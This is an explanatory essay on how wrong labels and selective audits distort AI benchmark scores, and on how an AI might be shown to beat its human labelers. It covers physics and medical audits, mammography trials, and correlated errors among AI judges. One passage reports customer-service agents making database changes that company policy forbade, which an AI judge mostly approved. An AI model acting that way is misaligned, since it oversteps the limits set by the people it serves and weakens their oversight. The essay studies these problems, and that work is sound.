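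Hawkins and colleagues note that discrepant analysis, which re-tests only the cases where two tests disagree, is not always worse than doing nothing, but they recommend also re-testing a random sample of the cases where the tests agree. In their invented example of 3,000 samples, a test's apparent sensitivity is 90%. Re-testing 200 samples from each cell of the two-by-two table with a perfect test gives an estimate of 95.6%, while discrepant analysis would give 98.6%. Their recommended design needs 800 re-tests. Using the perfect test on randomly chosen samples would take about 1,450 tests to reach the same precision.

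### The same mistake with an answer key

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model gets 60 of the other 80 questions right and matches the key's wrong answer on 12 of the 20 with wrong keys. It scores 72%. Of the 28 answers marked wrong, 20 are real mistakes and 8 are on questions where the key is wrong.

| Audit | Questions removed | Remaining score |
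|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Only the model's failures | 8 | 72 of 92 (78.3%) |
| All questions | 20 | 60 of 80 (75%) |

Auditors who check only the model's failures remove 8 bad questions that counted against it and keep 12 that counted in its favour. The gap between the scores after a partial and a full audit is larger if the auditors correct the answer keys instead of removing the questions. If the model answered the 8 questions correctly, correcting only those keys raises its score from 72% to 80%, while correcting all 20 lowers it to 68%.

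Auditing only one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model also answers 60 sound questions correctly and reproduces 12 wrong keys, including the 8 that the first model did not. Both models score 72% originally and 75% after a full audit. If the auditors review only the first model's failures, the second model scores 64 of 92, or 69.6%, and appears almost nine points worse than the first, even though the two are equally accurate.

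### An audit of physics benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six benchmarks and found that models are much better at physics than their scores suggest. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. On the other two, they reviewed questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly.

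| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 failures | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 failures | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

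HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts. Of the 98 failures, the reviewers attributed 8 to the model, 4 to the grading and 86 to the benchmark, because the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous or incomplete. They removed those 86 questions. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the total fell from 202 questions to 116, while the number of correct answers went from about 96 to about 91.

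That is fair if the 86 questions were defective, but nobody reviewed the 104 that the model had passed. If 20 of those also had wrong answer keys that the model reproduced, a full audit would have put its score at about 74%. Mistaken removals could matter more. If 20 of the 86 removed questions were sound and the model had failed them, its score should be about 67%. The reviewers saw the model's response and a preliminary AI review before deciding, which might have made them too ready to blame the question. When two reviewers judged the same question on these four benchmarks, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third reviewer settled the rest.

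The increases on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics are easier to trust because most of the apparent failures there were grading errors. For example, PHYBench's grader rejected $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had it in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

The cleanest evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids. Reviewers were told to outline their own approach to each question before reading the reference solution. The reviewers found defects in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose by 26 points with the same grader. Each question had only one reviewer, so some repairs may be wrong, but the rise cannot come from selecting questions that the model had failed.

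CritPt is harder to interpret because its official answers are secret and the reviewers had to derive their own. Before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 they reviewed. Most of the rise from 32.3% therefore comes from the new answers and grading, or from the different selection of questions. Ansari and colleagues suspect errors in the original grading. They cannot confirm this without the official answers, but they cite a separate audit by Anthropic in which a different model scored 88.4% after experts corrected 31 of the problems.

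Reviewing only one model's failures also affects how it compares with other models. On HLE-Physics, where reviewers checked only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points. On CMT-Benchmark, where they checked every question, its lead shrank from 7.5 to 2.0 points. Both question sets are small, so chance could explain part of the difference, but selective auditing would widen the lead, as happened on HLE-Physics.

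### A blinded audit of medical questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal avoided some of these problems when they tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. They had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys to 612 questions: all 107 that every model had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from the 1,448 that every model had answered correctly. They shuffled the questions and showed Claude each one with its answer choices and key, but not the models' answers or the group it came from. A second AI reviewer then tried to defend each key that Claude had flagged.

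In the end, 125 flags remained. They covered 61% of the questions that all models had missed, 13% of those on which the leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 that all models had solved. The auditor judged only 22 of the 125 answer keys plainly wrong. Most of the other questions were ambiguous or had a second, equally defensible answer.

The audit found no errors in 60 questions, but the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or some 70 of the 1,448 questions. The auditor is also a language model, so it may well share any false belief that all twelve models share with the answer key, and blinding cannot prevent that. Having doctors review a sample would be a stronger check. The audit also left out about 1,000 questions on which the leading models agreed but at least one weaker model failed.

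### Do rankings change?

A wrong answer key changes a ranking only if it affects some models more than others. This happened with GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of GSM8K's questions were ambiguous or had wrong keys, and that the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second after other researchers revised them. When leading models solve nearly all the sound questions, the flawed questions can decide the order, and a more accurate model can rank lower because its correct answers don't match the key's mistakes.

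Grading errors can have the same effect. Truong and colleagues found that the automated grader on one leaderboard accepted "$7" as an answer to a GSM8K question but rejected "$7.00", so a model could lose points because of how it writes numbers. About 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, and grading was the problem in 93% of those.

FrontierMath has a much higher error rate, but its errors may have changed the models' ranking less. A model has to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list, so it will rarely match a wrong answer key unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Most wrong keys should therefore lower the score of every model that solves the problem, which narrows the gaps between strong models without necessarily reversing their order. Epoch AI lists the corrections in its release notes but does not compare the rankings before and after them.

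In the medical audit, removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the models' ranking almost unchanged. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been tied, separated, by 0.3 points, or about nine questions out of nearly 3,000.

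## How could an AI be shown to be more accurate than its human labelers?

Suppose a radiologist labels a set of X-rays as healthy or ill, and an AI reads the same images. The AI can be more accurate than the radiologist only if it is right in some cases where they disagree. But scoring the AI against the radiologist's labels counts every disagreement as an error by the AI.

Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy and $b$ the accuracy of the labels. If each is as accurate on healthy patients as on ill ones, and their errors are independent, the AI and the labels agree at the rate $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. This is the same formula used for the three judges in the earlier example.

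An AI that is 95% accurate will agree with 90% accurate labels 86% of the time. Swapping the two accuracies doesn't change the result, so 86% agreement fits a 90% accurate AI and 95% accurate labels equally well. It also fits a perfect AI with 86% accurate labels, or an 86% accurate AI with perfect labels.

The full two-by-two table can show whether the AI or the labels are more accurate, but only if each is equally accurate on healthy and ill patients. In that case, if 10% of the patients are ill, the 95% accurate AI classifies 14% of all patients as ill, while the 90% accurate labels mark 18% as ill, so the two can be distinguished. Without that assumption, the same table also fits perfect labels and an AI that misses half of all cases.

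### Rankings and human agreement

If the labels are 90% accurate and errors are independent, the formula simplifies to a score of $0.1 + 0.8a$. More accurate systems still rank higher, although each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score. Shared errors can break this ranking:

| System | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100% | 90% |
| AI with independent errors | 99% | 89.2% |
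| AI with independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| AI that errs only where the labels are wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Second person with independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| Copy of the labeler | 90% | 100% |

If more than 42% of the 95% accurate AI's mistakes fall on mislabelled cases, it agrees with the labels more often than the 99% accurate AI does. If its mistakes were independent of the labelling errors, 10% would fall on those cases.

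The rate at which human experts agree with each other is not a ceiling on AI accuracy. Two people who are each 90% accurate agree only 82% of the time, while a 99% accurate AI agrees with either of them 89.2% of the time. The human agreement rate is lower because both people's errors reduce it, while the AI makes few errors.

Exceeding the human agreement rate doesn't prove that an AI is more accurate than people, though. The three-judge calculation described earlier would estimate this AI's accuracy at 99%, but the same three agreement rates also fit an AI that is only 90% accurate and shares 46% of its mistakes with each person. An AI could share that many mistakes if it had learned from both people's labels.

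### Who is right when they disagree?

The difference in accuracy between the AI and the labels depends only on the cases where one is right and the other is wrong:

$$a - b = P(\text{AI right, label wrong}) - P(\text{AI wrong, label right})$$

Re-checking only the cases where the AI and the labels disagree can fairly determine which is more accurate. This holds even if they share errors, because cases where both are wrong lower both accuracies equally. However, it inflates the estimate of the AI's own accuracy, as with the chlamydia tests. In the example with a 95% accurate AI and 90% accurate labels, they disagree on 14% of cases, and the AI is right in 68% of those.

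Showing that an AI is more accurate than its human labelers requires an adjudicator who doesn't favour either side. Suppose the AI is 90% accurate and the labels are 95% accurate, so the AI is right in only 32% of the disagreements. An adjudicator who repeats half of the AI's mistakes in these cases, and makes no others, will side with the AI in 66% of the disagreements, so the AI will wrongly appear more accurate than the labels.

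### Better panels

A panel of experts is the most obvious adjudicator. If three people are each 90% accurate and err independently, their majority vote is 97.2% accurate, but experts who look at the same unclear image rarely err independently.

In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, the benefit of AI help lost statistical significance under a new panel's grades. Those grades can also be used to compare the AI classifier with the repository labels. The classifier and the labels disagreed on seven of the 27 images that the panel did not call indeterminate, and the panel agreed with the classifier on three of the seven and with the labels on four. Seven images are far too few to show which is more accurate, and the researchers had selected the images to give the classifier a fixed number of errors against the labels.

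The panel was also a weak reference. Its members' agreement on the five-grade scale had a kappa of 0.181, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave higher grades on average than the repository, so a different threshold for calling a knee arthritic could explain many of the changes.

The new labels explain less of the lost benefit than they seem to. On the same 27 images, AI help had no significant benefit when judged against the old labels either. The benefit was also not significant when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as either all healthy or all arthritic.

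### Predicting the next reader

If experts disagree this much, researchers can estimate how often an AI would agree with another qualified reader instead of trying to estimate the truth. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, did this for an AI that detects cell nuclei in breast cancer slides. Five readers had examined 1,144 candidate nuclei from five patients, first without algorithmic suggestions and later with suggestions from a different algorithm.

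The AI agreed with the readers 54.7% of the time in both conditions, even though in about a fifth of the cases a reader agreed with the AI in one condition but not in the other. The changes in each direction almost cancelled out.

Olayinka then varied the statistical assumptions. The estimated agreement with a future reader ranged from about 42% to 65% without suggestions and from 41% to 64% with them. Much of that range came from varying how strongly the AI's and readers' decisions were related beyond what the model explained. The difference between the two conditions stayed within about one percentage point of zero, but in simulations where this relationship differed between conditions, the 95% intervals for the difference never contained the true value.

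Measuring an AI's agreement with doctors helps predict how often they will dispute its output, but it can't show that the AI is more accurate than they are. Readers marked about 80% of the nuclei that the AI had rejected, and under this measure these all count as failures, whether the AI or the reader was right.

### Waiting for outcomes

Later events can settle some disagreements that experts can't settle from an image. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, it may grow until a doctor finds it some other way. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used such later diagnoses in a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

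The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the trial's three main analyses, gives the detection rates.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
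| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not. Its confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening caught, so it can rise even if nobody benefits. If the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women had all been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4%. The interval cancers are therefore better evidence, but they leave the size of the benefit uncertain. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not have deaths or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) as endpoints. It also compared radiologists with and without AI support, so it provides little evidence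 about AI on its own. A larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years has just begun in England, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, comes closer to testing an AI against the radiologists' labels. It enrolled women whose mammograms radiologists had judged negative but whose AI risk scores were in the top 6.9%, a cut-off given in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these women to have an MRI or not.

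*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, after 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the interval cancer rate without it must have been at least that high. That minimum is about 11 times the rate in the control group of the other trial, although the populations and follow-up periods differ.

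The AI had picked up information that was missing from the negative readings. This doesn't mean the radiologists misread those mammograms, because the AI predicts risk, and some of the tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rates also correspond to only about 17 women in one group and 3 in the other.

### Answers that can be checked

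In some fields, an AI's answer can be checked right away. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. The result doesn't depend on whether any human could have found the proof or would have believed it, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites AI solutions with formal proofs to two problems that had no earlier human answer to serve as a label: the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a long-standing conjecture about percolation.

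One benchmark has 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, with answers from the experts who contributed them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, at first seemed to get several problems wrong. The experts rechecked their own solutions to those problems and found subtle errors. Wherever they had made an error, Astra's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

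When Astra's answers differed from the experts' original solutions, Astra was right in several cases and wrong in one, so by this count it was more accurate. The comparison is fairly convincing because an expert can trace an error in a calculation to a particular line, unlike an error in a judgement about a blurry X-ray. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is a little less certain, because the paper describes re-examining only its apparent errors. If Astra had matched a wrong reference answer, the error would have gone unnoticed, but that would be rare because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. Some experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors somewhat more likely.

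Simple checks can help with everyday tasks too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested customer service agents that could change a company's database. In 11 cases that human annotators confirmed, an agent made a change that the company's policy forbade. An AI judge that read the conversations approved at least 10 of the 11. A rule caught all 11 only by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a case twice, so its consistency did not show that it was accurate.

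### Other AI models as adjudicators

Most disputes between an AI and its labelers have no formal proof or later outcome to settle them, and human experts are expensive. Developers could ask other AI models to decide who is right, but those models may make the same mistakes as the AI being evaluated.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Models used as judges overrated less accurate models, whose mistakes they partly shared. They also marked correct answers wrong whenever they had the question wrong themselves, so an AI that has surpassed its judge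 is underrated.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar results with newer models. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to choose the better of two responses and were 91–93% accurate. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that they erred independently and 1 that they always failed together. The usual formula for how many independent judges $n$ correlated ones are worth is

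$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation. The three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula and found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time.

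However, these researchers measured shared errors against labels that can be wrong. If three models all correctly reject a wrong label, the researchers record a shared error. This matters most for accurate models, which make few mistakes of their own. If 5% of the labels were wrong and three models with a measured accuracy of 92% erred independently, the measured correlation would still be about 0.56, the same as Hossain and colleagues found. Wrong labels might therefore explain part of the apparent rise in shared errors among better models.

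Wrong labels probably don't explain all of the correlation between models' errors. On a second dataset, the same three models were only 71% accurate and the correlation was 0.60, which wrong labels could fully explain only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Wrong labels probably didn't cause this, because real events settle most forecasts, but unlikely events can also make sensible forecasters err together. By contrast, a small study, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 questions.

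Choosing dissimilar models somewhat reduces shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models and found that pairs whose text had less similar patterns shared fewer failures on ten benchmarks. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

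Finding out which errors the judges share still requires a sample of trusted labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

### Learning from weaker labels

An AI can also surpass its labelers during training. As with the fracture labels discussed earlier, a model can average out random errors but tends to learn systematic ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using small models as stand-ins for human labelers. They trained a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and measured how much of the gap between the two it closed:

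$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model is 60% accurate, and a strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on true labels, then training on the weak labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. With the best method tested, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

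*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that these gains depend heavily on complementary knowledge, meaning that the strong model knows things its weak supervisor doesn't. If both have the same misconception, the supervisor's labels will only reinforce it.

Researchers must measure all three accuracies in the formula against trusted labels that they held back from training. If they used the weak labels instead, a strong model that copied those labels would score 100% and beat a more accurate one. Burns and colleagues avoided this by choosing tasks with known answers. When an AI knows more than the people supervising it, the held-back labels have to come from a source more reliable than those people, such as a later outcome or a checked proof.
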